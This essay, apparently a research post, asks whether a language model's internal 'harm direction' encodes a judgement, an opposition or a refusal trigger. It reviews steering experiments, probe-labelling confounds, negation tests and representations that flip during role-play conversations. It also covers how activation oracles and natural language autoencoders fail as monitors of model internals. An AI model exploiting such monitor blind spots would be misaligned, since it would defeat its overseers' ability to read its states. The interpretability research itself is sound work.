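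In a language model, the layers that produce the harm reading would be the sender and the later layers the receiver. Suppose the user has written two cruel messages, will certainly send one, and asks the model to choose. If the later layers treat a high reading as an instruction to refuse, the model should refuse to choose. If they treat it as an estimate of how bad each message is, they can compare the estimates, and the model should choose the milder one.

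A tight connection to behaviour might also mean that a state has no content. In the slides for a talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin gives the example of a person conditioned to turn left whenever they reach a certain junction. Turning left expresses no attitude to the junction, whereas backing away from a rearing cobra expresses an attitude to the cobra. The talk is about experiences that feel good or bad, but the contrast doesn't depend on feeling. A model that produces "I can't help with that" whenever the reading is high could be like the person at the junction.

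### Ward on triggers

In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) asks when a state that shapes behaviour counts as a representation. A state that reliably causes one specific behaviour is only a "trigger". When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle more likely to contract, and we explain nothing more by adding that it represents the command "contract!"

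Directive content helps explain behaviour when a system reaches the same outcome in different ways. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex, which helps to plan movement, can make the monkey grasp an object with different fingers or from different starting positions. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. We can explain why these different behaviours lead to the same result by saying that the state represents that result.

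Ward therefore sets two conditions. First, the state must make a specific causal contribution to the outcome, so that, roughly, small changes in the state produce correspondingly fine changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep a person balanced while throwing a ball, but those parts don't represent "throw the ball", because balance is necessary for almost everything a person does. Second, the state must be "decouplable" from any particular behaviour, meaning that it could bring about the outcome in more than one way, even if it has never had to.

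Suppose researchers steer upwards along the harm direction in three conversations. When the user asks for the humiliating message, the model declines. When the message is already in the team's channel, the model offers to delete it. When the user asks the model to schedule the message for tomorrow, it suggests talking to the colleague first. These behaviours all protect the colleague, so the direction meets the second condition. If the model instead produces the same refusal each time, even when the user asks only for a summary of the morning's posts, the direction looks like a trigger for refusal.

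This depends on what counts as a different behaviour. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, I won't write this" differ in wording, but a heart beating at 80 beats per minute also differs from one beating at 90, and Ward doesn't want hearts to have directive content. Ward suggests two replies. We could use the purpose of the explanation to decide which differences matter, although the same state might then be a representation in one explanation and not in another. Or we could count two behaviours as different only if the system that uses the representation treats them differently, although this may be circular. For the harm direction, it seems reasonable to ignore differences in wording and to count refusing and deleting as different behaviours, since they change different things in the world.

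Ward's view seems to contradict the signalling view. A direction that always leads to the same refusal is a clear instruction on the signalling view but only a trigger on Ward's. Ward replies that the signalling theorists assume a signal is a representation and ask only which kind of content it has. The signalling theorists may also mean that an instruction is tied to an outcome, which the receiver can bring about by different movements, in which case the two views are compatible.

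Ward's conditions don't distinguish opposition from a judgement of harm, because such a judgement combined with a general aim of preventing harm would produce the same three behaviours. Having the model choose between two insults for a play can distinguish the two. The table shows what upward steering should do in each case, assuming that the model keeps its general aim of avoiding harm and that the play doesn't change the direction's role.

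| What the direction is | The user asks for the message | The message is already posted and the user asks for a summary | The model chooses the more wounding insult, with steering on the first only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of harm | The model declines or softens it | It offers to delete the post | It chooses the first more often |
| A directive against the hurt | The model declines or softens it | It offers to delete the post | It chooses the first less often |
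| A trigger for refusal | The model refuses | It refuses to summarise | It refuses to choose |

A pushmi-pullyu direction could give the same results as a directive. To identify a pushmi-pullyu direction, researchers would also have to show that the model's opposition doesn't depend on a separate judgement of harm elsewhere in the network.

Researchers have begun to vary conditions in this way when they study goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate a two-dimensional grid towards a goal. They varied the size of the grid and the density of obstacles, compared the model's moves with the best possible ones, and analysed its internal representations. The obstacles matter for Ward's purposes because they force the model to take different routes to the same place. Friedman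 and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue more generally that methods that match internal directions to beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile, and that interpretability should be grounded in behaviour.

### Williams on intention-like representations

The philosopher Iwan Williams has asked whether language models already contain states that resemble intentions. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, Williams discusses the paper *Intention-like representations in language models?*, which compares two kinds of internal state with five features of human intentions:

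- **Directive function:** an intention to put beer in the fridge leads someone to change what is in the fridge.
- **Distality:** people can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
- **Abstraction:** an intention to get a well-paid job leaves open which job.
- **Commitment:** an intention settles the choice between conflicting desires, and people don't usually reconsider it without a reason.
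- **Planning:** someone who intends to go on holiday next summer also has to buy tickets, and should turn down plans that conflict with the trip.

The first kind of state is a "function vector". If a prompt contains pairs of opposites such as "rich, poor" and "big, small", followed by "up", a language model will usually answer "down". Eric Todd and colleagues extracted a vector that helps produce this behaviour. When they added it while a model was processing the word "common", with no examples in the prompt, the model answered "rare".

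The second kind comes from Anthropic's research on its model Claude. The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it write a second line that rhymed. A feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude had written any of that line. This feature made "rabbit" more likely as the final word and also influenced the words leading up to it. The researchers found signs that a more general feature for producing a rhyme activated features for several suitable words, which looks like choosing a means to an end.

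Williams finds fairly strong evidence for distality and abstraction, and good evidence of planning in the poem, but considers commitment the weakest point. Features for other rhymes, such as "habit", were active at the same time as those for "rabbit" and also influenced the line. The model samples each next word from a probability distribution, so it might end the poem with "rabbit" on most runs and "habit" on others. Williams thinks this is closer to leaning towards an outcome than to settling on one.

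Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found that the vectors were nearly perpendicular. This weakens the case that a function vector represents an abstract task such as "give the opposite", since the model seems to use different vectors for different formats. *Causality ≠ Invariance* also reports that the components that encode the abstract concept differ from those that drive the model's performance. If harm works the same way, a probe that generalises well across formats could detect the model's representation of harm but miss the components that affect its behaviour.

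Even if the harm direction lacks commitment, it could still carry opposition, because opposition is a kind of desire, and desires can conflict. The model's decision about what to write would be a separate state. The first feature, directive function, is the important one for the harm direction, and Williams identifies two complications with it.

A state's role may also depend on when it is active. While a model is processing the prompt, it isn't yet producing a reply, so a state may only describe the prompt then, even if the same state has a directive role once the reply begins. Researchers often measure the harm direction at the end of the user's request, when both roles are possible. They could instead steer along it only during the request in one set of trials and only during the reply in another. If steering changes what the model says about the message's effects in the first set, and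 only whether it goes on writing in the second, then the direction's role depends on the stage of processing.

The other complication is that "function" has two senses. In a minimal sense, a state's function is just its causal role in the system. In Millikan's richer sense, it also depends on why the system has the state, so for a language model we also have to look at its training.

### Whether later training changes a direction's function

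Developers first train a language model to predict text, mostly text that people wrote. In a novel or an online argument, what follows a cruel remark differs from what follows a friendly one. A model that tracks what people call cruel or harmful will therefore predict better, and training will tend to strengthen whatever does the tracking. Later, developers have the model write its own responses and reward the ones they prefer, including refusals of harmful requests, which strengthens whatever leads to those responses. The harm direction may have begun as a description and become a directive, but these two stages alone don't show that it did.

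Some philosophical work supports parts of this argument. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation, including theories like Millikan's. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, are agents, and that systems trained by supervised learning, which teaches them to match given answers, are not. A model that learns to predict text is learning in this second way.

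*AI assertion* argues that the outputs of models trained only to predict text don't have descriptive functions. An internal state could still have one, because continuing a novel well may require tracking which remarks a character finds cruel, even though nothing in the novel is true. But training can strengthen such a state only through its effects on the model's predictions. The state therefore influences the output from the beginning, so the first stage of training doesn't select for tracking alone.

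The second step has a more serious problem, because rewards can give a state a new use without making it a directive. Suppose the client who hired Anscombe's detective gives the detective's list to a shop assistant, who fetches everything on it. The list was a record and is now an order, although nobody has changed a word. Suppose instead that the client uses the list to check what the man already has, so that she can buy him something else as a present. This use is also new, but the list is still a record.

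Reward training could teach the later layers to treat a high reading on the harm direction as an order to refuse, or it could give them an aim of refusing harmful requests and have them use the reading to identify those requests. The model would refuse the same requests and receive the same rewards in either case. Training also adjusts the network's weights together, so the direction's influence on refusals might be a side effect of changes that increased reward in some other way.

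Rewards may not be responsible for the evaluative directions researchers have found. Gilg and colleagues fitted a preference vector to a model's choices between tasks, and Butlin suggests in a comment that this vector appears to come more from the model's representation of a persona than from reinforcement learning. A model could have learned to represent a character's preferences by predicting stories, before it received any rewards.

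*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for basing a component's function on what people design, deploy or use the system to do, rather than on its training history. It calls such functions "deployment functions". On this view, a component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function, even if the designers don't know about it. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The paper holds that forming these structures was the minerals' function, although the Romans knew nothing of them. It adds that interpretability researchers mostly want to explain how a model performs the tasks people use it for now, which may differ from what training selected for.

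This proposal avoids the problems of reconstructing a training history, but it doesn't settle what the harm direction contributes. If a company deploys an assistant to refuse cruel requests, the direction could help by carrying a judgement of harm or opposition to it. The proposal also seems to imply that the direction's function can change while the network stays the same. If another company used an identical copy only to label messages as cruel or harmless, the direction's function would be to help label them.

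Researchers could test whether reward training changed the direction's role by comparing the same model before and after that training. They would fit the harm direction in the earlier model, check that it still separates hurtful messages from harmless ones in the later model, and steer along it in both. A third copy, given the same amount of extra training on text prediction alone, would show which changes were due to the rewards.

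Suppose steering makes only the rewarded model refuse the humiliating message, but still makes both models more likely to choose the first insult for the play. The direction then probably still carries a judgement of harm, and the rewarded model has learned a new use for it. If steering instead makes the rewarded model less likely to choose that insult, but still leads it to offer to delete the posted message, that is much better evidence that the direction has become directive.

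## Finding the direction and testing it as a belief

Researchers have to find a harm direction before they can steer along it or compare it across two stages of training. They collect requests, label each one, and fit a direction to the labels. The choice of labels affects which direction they get.

### How labels shape the direction

Researchers can ask people to rate how harmful each request is. A direction fitted to these ratings may track the model's own view of the request or its estimate of what people would say. An anthropologist can record that a community finds a joke offensive without finding it offensive herself, and a model could likewise represent people's ratings without sharing their judgment.

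Researchers can also ask the model whether each request is harmful and use its answers as labels. Where the model disagrees with people, these labels reflect the model's view, which suits a study of its judgement. But if the researchers read the activation just before the answer, the model is about to say "yes" whenever the label is "harmful", so they may find a direction for saying "yes" instead of one for harmfulness. Asking "Is this harmless?" about half of the requests removes this correlation.

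Refusals are easy to collect, but models refuse for many reasons. A model may decline to reproduce song lyrics without representing anyone as getting hurt. Labels based on the model's choices between tasks, like those used to find Gilg and colleagues' preference vector, also reflect how difficult or tedious the tasks are.

On most requests these labels agree, and this makes it hard to tell which of them a direction is tracking. Suppose a model's activations have only two coordinates. The first is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The second is 1 if the model is going to refuse and −1 if it is going to accept. The model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. A researcher labels the requests by harm and takes the difference of means:

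average for harmful requests = (1, 0.95 − 0.05) = (1, 0.9)

average for harmless requests = (−1, 0.05 − 0.95) = (−1, −0.9)

difference = (2, 1.8), which points the same way as (1, 0.9)

If the researcher balances the data so that the model refuses half of the requests under each harm label, the second coordinate averages zero in both groups and the direction becomes (1, 0).

| Request | Activation | Score along (1, 0.9) | Score along (1, 0) |
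|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (1, 1) | 1.9 | 1 |
| Harmful, accepted | (1, −1) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Harmless, refused | (−1, 1) | −0.1 | −1 |
| Harmless, accepted | (−1, −1) | −1.9 | −1 |

The unbalanced direction still separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, because every harmful request scores above zero and every harmless one below. Someone who checked only its accuracy would therefore not notice that nearly half of its weight is on refusal. This matters most for the harmful requests that the model accepts, which a developer most needs to catch. They score barely higher than the harmless requests that the model refuses, so a little noise would make the two groups overlap.

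Labelling the same requests by refusal would have given almost the same direction. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the difference of means points along (0.9, 1), about six degrees from (1, 0.9). One researcher might publish a "harm direction" and another a "refusal direction" after finding nearly the same direction.

Balancing makes the dataset much smaller. Out of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the model accepts only 50 of the harmful ones and refuses only 50 of the harmless ones, so a balanced set contains 200 requests instead of 2,000. The rare cases may also be unusual in other ways. A model often accepts a harmful request because someone has disguised it, so more of the harmful requests than the harmless ones in a balanced set would be disguised.

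Balancing also removes only what varies with refusal. A model might be against a harmful request and write the text anyway, perhaps with a warning at the end. If it is against every harmful request, including those it accepts, balancing leaves that opposition at full strength across the harmful group, still mixed into the first coordinate. Checking whether activations cluster by harm or by refusal would not reveal this either, so the researcher needs to test what the direction does once it has been separated from refusal.

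### Four standards for a belief

Friedman and Duede ask which features an internal state must have to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model should be right. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language, where the interpreter starts with whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. For harm, rat poison in a soup is a better starting point than a satirical cartoon that people disagree about. But many properties coincide on easy questions. A plainly true sentence is usually easy to verify online, and a plainly harmful request usually contains alarming words.

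Coherence requires the readings to fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the method should also work for negations and for sentences joined by "and". Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but coherent readings can't strongly favour both "even" and "odd". Coherence alone doesn't identify belief, because a direction for "most Westerners believe this" could also be coherent. Perfect coherence is also too much to expect. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in the models it examined, and treats the departures as something to study rather than a reason to abandon the framework.

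Uniformity requires the same direction to work across subjects. If truth pointed one way for sentences about cities and the opposite way for sentences about plants, the representation would fail this standard, even if we could read it accurately within each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity partly because researchers most want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answers. The remaining standard is use, which the umbrella example illustrated.

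Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards to directions for truth. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the activations that pass from layer to layer and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Training probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for the attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard philosophical accounts of belief.

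The result for uniformity has another possible explanation. A probe trained on many subjects is fitted to work tolerably well across all of them, so it may yield a single direction even if the model uses a somewhat different one for each. A stricter test is to fit a separate direction to each subject and compare them, but the usual measure, the angle between two directions, can mislead. If activations vary only in their first coordinate, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 3) are 72 degrees apart, yet their scores differ by the same constant for every request. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) allows for this by giving little weight to dimensions in which the test data hardly vary. The adjusted measure predicted almost perfectly how well truth probes would transfer between subjects (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary measure).

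Researchers could run the same comparison for harm by fitting one direction to insults, another to poisons and a third to fraud, then testing each on the other two. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also found that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, reorganises the directions for truth, so a result from a base model may not hold for the assistant built from it.

### Changed facts and negated sentences

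Researchers can test a harm direction for accuracy by changing the facts while keeping the words as similar as possible. For example, a user might mention one of Tom's allergies and then ask for help with one of two plans.

| | Put peanuts in Tom's curry | Take the cat to Tom's flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Tom is allergic to peanuts** | Harmful | Harmless |
| **Tom is allergic to cats** | Harmless | Harmful |

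Each allergy and each plan appears once in a harmful case and once in a harmless one. The harmful pair and the harmless pair therefore contain the same phrases, and a direction that only added up how alarming each phrase is would give both pairs the same total. It could not score both harmful cases above both harmless ones. To pass, the direction has to reflect how the allergy and the plan combine.

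Negation is a simple test of coherence, and early truth probes failed it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", none of them negated. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not solve the problem. However, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later found that truth directions held up better under negation in more capable models.

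In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested negation on harmful material in 16 models. They paired harmful statements with safe ones. Some pairs differed in wording, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and others differed only by the word "not". They added "Yes" or "No" after each statement and trained a probe without labels using contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction along which the scores for "Yes" and "No" add up to one.

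Sadiekh and colleagues then measured how far each model contradicted itself. If *p* is the score for agreeing with the safe statement and *q* the score for agreeing with the harmful one, and the scores for disagreeing are 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*, their index is

contradiction = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

With *p* = 0.92 and *q* = 0.14, the index is about 0.20. With *p* = 0.85 and *q* = 0.88, it is about 0.77 because, according to the probe, the model agrees with both statements. A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the index by 0.32 on average, whereas the difference between negated and reworded pairs was only 0.07. The readings therefore depended on the meaning of "not" and not just on the presence of an extra word. Even so, in the larger models only 28% of layers separated safe statements from harmful ones with at least 75%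 accuracy.

These scores measure whether the model accepts a statement, not whether what it describes is harmful. An assistant should also reject the harmful statements in the pairs, so a direction for "acceptable to say" would pass the test as easily as a direction for "true". Separating the two would require testing hurtful truths and harmless falsehoods, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

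A negation test for the harm direction should use requests. A user could ask for a message about the office party that mentions the colleague being sick on the carpet, or for one that doesn't mention it. The embarrassing detail appears in both requests, but only the first message would humiliate her. Adding a second negation ("don't leave out that she was sick") should raise the reading again, and replacing "don't" with a nonsense word would show whether the direction responds to the negation's meaning.

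### Conditionals and entailment

A sentence can describe something as harmful without asserting that it is. For example, someone can accept "If this message is harmful, she will complain to HR" while thinking the message is friendly. The philosopher Peter Geach used sentences like this against expressivist theories, because a person who says "if lying is wrong" is not disapproving of lying.

The harm reading should therefore be lower after the conditional than after "This message is harmful". A direction that tracks only the concept of harm would give a high reading after both, so this comparison can rule out such a direction. It can't distinguish a judgement from an opposition, because the reading should be lower after the conditional in either case.

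Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, told models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is actually red. Capable models answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. They found that the two colours use a shared slot in the computation, which does not mark either colour as believed or real, and that the model separates belief from reality by how it routes information through the slot. If models handle harm in the same way, a harm direction could give the same high reading for "it is harmful", "if it is harmful" and "Anna thinks it is harmful". The direction would then carry only the content, and researchers would have to look for the judgement in the routing.

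The conditional can also help test use, like the "cedar" and "birch" rule. Researchers could leave it in the conversation, steer upwards along the direction while the model processes the message, and ask it whether the colleague will complain. If the direction carries a judgement, steering should make the model predict a complaint more often. It should have the opposite effect when the conditional is "If this message is harmless, she will complain to HR". If the model predicts more complaints with both conditionals, the steering has probably just made its predictions more negative in general.

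Schouten, Bloem and colleagues ran tests like these on truth directions in Llama 2 and OLMo models in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024). They gave a model one or more premises followed by a conclusion, and measured the model's activations along the truth direction at the conclusion. For example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" supports the conclusion "The children are wet". On a set of school science questions, a difference-in-means probe on the smaller Llama 2 model gave conclusions an average probability of being true of 0.49 without premises, 0.71 with premises that supported them and 0.31 with premises that contradicted them, although the probe's training data contained no premises.

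Irrelevant text had a large effect too. For the same probe, an unrelated premise moved the reading about 79% as far as a relevant one, and a string of random characters moved it 68% as far. Training the probe with premises present reduced both effects but didn't remove them. Any test that adds a fact and measures the change in the harm reading therefore needs to compare it with the change caused by an irrelevant sentence.

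Schouten and colleagues also shifted the larger Llama 2 model's representation of each premise backwards along the truth direction, without changing the text. Conclusions that followed from the premises became less probable, by at most about ten percentage points, and conclusions that contradicted the premises became more probable. They infer that the direction is one of the causes of the model's inference. On Archer's account of direction of fit, this is the right kind of evidence because the state is serving as a premise.

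For harm, the premises should avoid alarming words. A user might mention that a colleague's husband died in March, then ask for a message inviting her to bring him to the summer party. Neither sentence sounds aggressive, but together they imply that the message will hurt her. In the control, the user could instead mention that the office moved in March. If the reading rises at the request only when the husband has died, researchers could lower it at that point and see whether the model still predicts that she will be upset.

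Whether a model treats a premise as true can depend on what the text asserts or on the model's own estimate of whether the premise is true. Schouten and colleagues found that, in its later layers, the version of OLMo trained to follow instructions was more sensitive to what the text asserted than the version without that training. When such a test is run on an assistant, the reading may therefore reflect the user's account of the facts even where the model's own estimate counts against it.

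### Directions that change during a conversation

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply to a single moment and leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, but an assistant may talk to the same user for hours. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a direction can pass testing in an empty conversation and give reversed readings a few turns later.

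They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google. They asked it yes/no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and recorded its activations while it processed the word "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. For each set of questions, they subtracted the non-factual answer's score on this direction from the factual answer's score and added up the differences. A positive total, or margin, means that the factual answers scored higher overall.

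In a simple demonstration, the user announced that it was opposite day, and two sample questions followed with reversed answers. The margin became negative, so false answers lay on the "factual" side. A direction fitted to ethical questions also flipped. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that both directions may have tracked the answer the model treated as appropriate, rather than facts or ethics as such. In ordinary conversation, the appropriate answer is the factual or ethical one.

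A direction that carries "this is the answer to give" has directive content, even though the researchers used labels about what is ethical. The labels alone would never have revealed this, but the opposite-day prompt did by making the called-for answer differ from the true one. Anyone fitting a harm direction could run into the same problem.

Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day examples in the training data to find a better factuality direction. They did not repeat this for ethics, so it is still unknown whether the model has an ethics direction that still works under the opposite-day instruction. Researchers could do the same for harm by training on conversations in which the user asks the model to call harmful things harmless.

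The improved factuality direction still flipped in longer conversations. The researchers replayed scripted conversations as if Gemma had written the chatbot's side. In one, the chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Gemma's readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but its readings for questions on the conversation's topic reversed. Its accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

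So control questions on an unrelated topic would have given false reassurance. If a user has spent an hour persuading a model that humiliation builds character, the harm direction's continued response to poison is little evidence of how it now responds to insults. Researchers need control questions on the topic of the conversation, asked at the same point in it.

Lampinen and colleagues think reversals like this happen because the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, and they prefer this explanation to a change of belief. When a script had two chatbots argue over whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at the user's request had much less effect. If the representations are adapting to a role, the state could, on Archer's account, be more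 like a fantasy than a belief.

Steering was unstable too. A separate direction, fitted for this experiment at the point just before the answer, pushed the model towards "yes" in an empty conversation. After the chakra conversation, steering with the same direction pushed the model towards "no", but after the consciousness conversation it pushed towards "yes" again. Steering results from short prompts are therefore weak evidence of what a direction does later in a conversation, and a result from one long conversation may not hold in another.

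### Why a desire could pass the same tests

Suppose a harm direction passes all these tests. It responds to Tom's allergies and to the word "not", the model infers the hurt from the news about the colleague's husband, and the readings hold up in long conversations. These results make it unlikely that the direction only detects alarming words or triggers refusals, but they don't show that it carries a judgement, because an opposition that depends on a judgement would respond to the same changes.

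A simple comparison is a fire detector that switches a water pump on when there is a fire and off when the fire is out. An engineer measuring the current in the pump's power cable could detect fires in every room as accurately as the detector does. But that current drives the pump that puts out the fire, whereas the detector's signal only reports the fire.

A model's opposition could follow its judgement of harm just as closely. Accuracy, coherence and uniformity all concern readings, so they can't distinguish opposition from judgement. Passing these tests is still good evidence that the model judges harm somewhere, since its opposition could hardly follow the facts about Tom's allergies unless something in the model registered them.

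We can learn more from testing how the model uses the direction. If steering upwards makes the model predict a complaint to HR, that suggests the direction represents a judgement, although, as in the "cedar" test, the model might be inferring harm from its own reluctance. The result also doesn't rule out a pushmi-pullyu state, which would be both a judgement and an opposition.

Better labels can help here, because "harmful" often means both that something hurts and that it ought not to happen. Putting a dislocated shoulder back into place is very painful, but almost nobody is against it. Researchers could label requests by whether they lead to pain, and include many like a request for instructions on resetting a shoulder. They could also include requests for things that cause no pain but that the model opposes, such as forging a signature on a harmless form. If the shoulder request scores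 high along a direction and the forgery request scores low, the direction tracks pain rather than opposition.

### Tools that turn activations into text

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, which suggests a shortcut. Researchers could simply ask whether the model is against the message.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model, the oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers insert the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question. In training, the oracle classifies activations, predicts the text before or after them, and answers questions about the instructions the other model received. The researchers know the correct answers because they have the text. They have no such answers about whether a model judges a request harmful or is against it, so training has not checked the oracle's replies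 to that question.

A natural language autoencoder does without questions. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, one model turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and a second model turns the description back into an activation, R(*z*). Training makes the squared distance between them,

‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²,

as small as possible on average. For three Claude models, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the rebuilt activations captured about 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals. It objects that this score compares vectors, not claims, so a high score does not show that the description is true. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the descriptions include false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not make these less frequent.

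This objection is especially serious for attitudes. Suppose the description of an activation ends "and the assistant is against this". If the second model has learned to rebuild the same vector from "and the assistant judges this harmful", training does not favor the correct phrase. Researchers can check by swapping the phrases and comparing how far each rebuilt vector is from the original. If the distance hardly changes, the choice of phrase carried almost no information about the activation. A large change would show that the second model links the phrases to different vectors, but not that it links each phrase to the right attitude.

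The words may also come from the describing model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses results in which explanations drew on the describing model's processing instead of that of the model under study. Both parts of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model they describe, and an assistant that learns a user wants to humiliate someone will readily write that the assistant objects. It might write this even if the activation contained only the topic of the request.

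An oracle's failure to mention opposition is not conclusive either, because the oracle may be unable to report it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in an activation and whether an oracle can put it into words, and studies oracles that develop blind spots for particular concepts.

These tools are therefore more useful for finding the content of a state than for identifying the attitude. They could become useful for attitudes too if researchers tested them on models trained to have known attitudes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that activation oracles have recovered secret information that researchers had fine-tuned into a model. Researchers could similarly train one copy of a model to protect people from insults and another to pick the insults that hurt most, and check that both still judge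 equally well which insults hurt. They could then give an oracle activations from each copy as it read the same message, before it began to reply. If the oracle could identify which copy was against the message, without having been trained on either copy, its answers about attitudes would start to count as evidence.

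## Separating the judgement of harm from the tendency to refuse

Models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so a direction fitted to either harmfulness or refusal tends to partly track the other. The requests a model gets wrong can help separate the two. Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in 2024, and researchers often assumed that it also encoded harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this assumption on harmful requests that models accept and harmless requests that they refuse.

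### The end of the request and the end of the prompt

Zhao and colleagues studied versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 trained to follow instructions. The software that runs these models adds a few fixed tokens after each request to mark the end of the user's turn. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last fixed token, which ends the prompt. The model has processed the entire request by the first position, and the fixed tokens add no information about it because they are the same for every request. Any difference between the two positions therefore comes from further processing.

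The researchers sorted requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and accepted, harmless and refused, harmless and accepted. They used only plain requests for this, with none of the disguises that often explain why a model accepts something harmful. At each position they averaged the activations of the two groups that the model handles correctly. They then asked which average the mistakes resembled more, using a score of this form:

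*s* = cos(*x*, *m*₁) − cos(*x*, *m*₂)

Here *x* is the activation for one request, *m*₁ is the average activation for harmful requests that the model refuses, and *m*₂ is the average activation for harmless requests that it accepts. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A positive *s* therefore means that the activation is more like those for refused harmful requests than those for accepted harmless ones.

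| Request | At the end of the request, the activation is closer to | At the end of the prompt, the activation is closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted | Harmful requests the model refuses | Harmless requests the model accepts |
| Harmless, refused | Harmless requests the model accepts | Harmful requests the model refuses |

The activations group by harm at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also examined the neighbouring tokens. In all three models, the last token of the request was the only one where harmful requests that the model accepted fell on the harmful side and harmless requests that it refused fell on the harmless side.

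This shows which property is stronger at each position, but the other may still be present. For example, activations might have a harm coordinate of 3 or −3 and a refusal coordinate of 2 or −2. The average would then be (3, 2) for harmful requests that the model refuses and (−3, −2) for harmless requests that it accepts. A harmful request that it accepts would be at (3, −2), which is closer to the first average because 3 is larger than 2, although refusal still accounts for a good part of the activation.

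*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises another difficulty. The activations at the end of the prompt might also group by harm, if the model misjudged the harmfulness of the requests it wrongly accepts or refuses. A model that took a harmful request to be harmless would accept it, and its activation would resemble those for harmless requests. This would mean that the model judges the request correctly at the request's last token and reverses that judgement a few tokens later. That seems unlikely, but grouping alone can't rule it out, so the researchers turned to steering.

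Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from the end of the request, as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and the refusal direction from the end of the prompt. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *HARC* that the same sets of harmful and harmless requests can supply both directions, with only the token position changed. In Llama 2 the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies from one category of risk to another, whereas the refusal direction is more consistent. The harmfulness direction is therefore less belief-like than the refusal direction by the uniformity standard that Herrmann and Levinstein set for beliefs. But poisoning and fraud are different kinds of harm, and a model could well judge them differently and then refuse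 both in the same way.

### The reply inversion task

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes the models refuse harmless requests. For example, if researchers add the refusal direction while a model handles a question about baking a cake, it apologises and says it cannot provide the information. Counting only refusals would therefore give researchers no reason to think that the two directions do different jobs.

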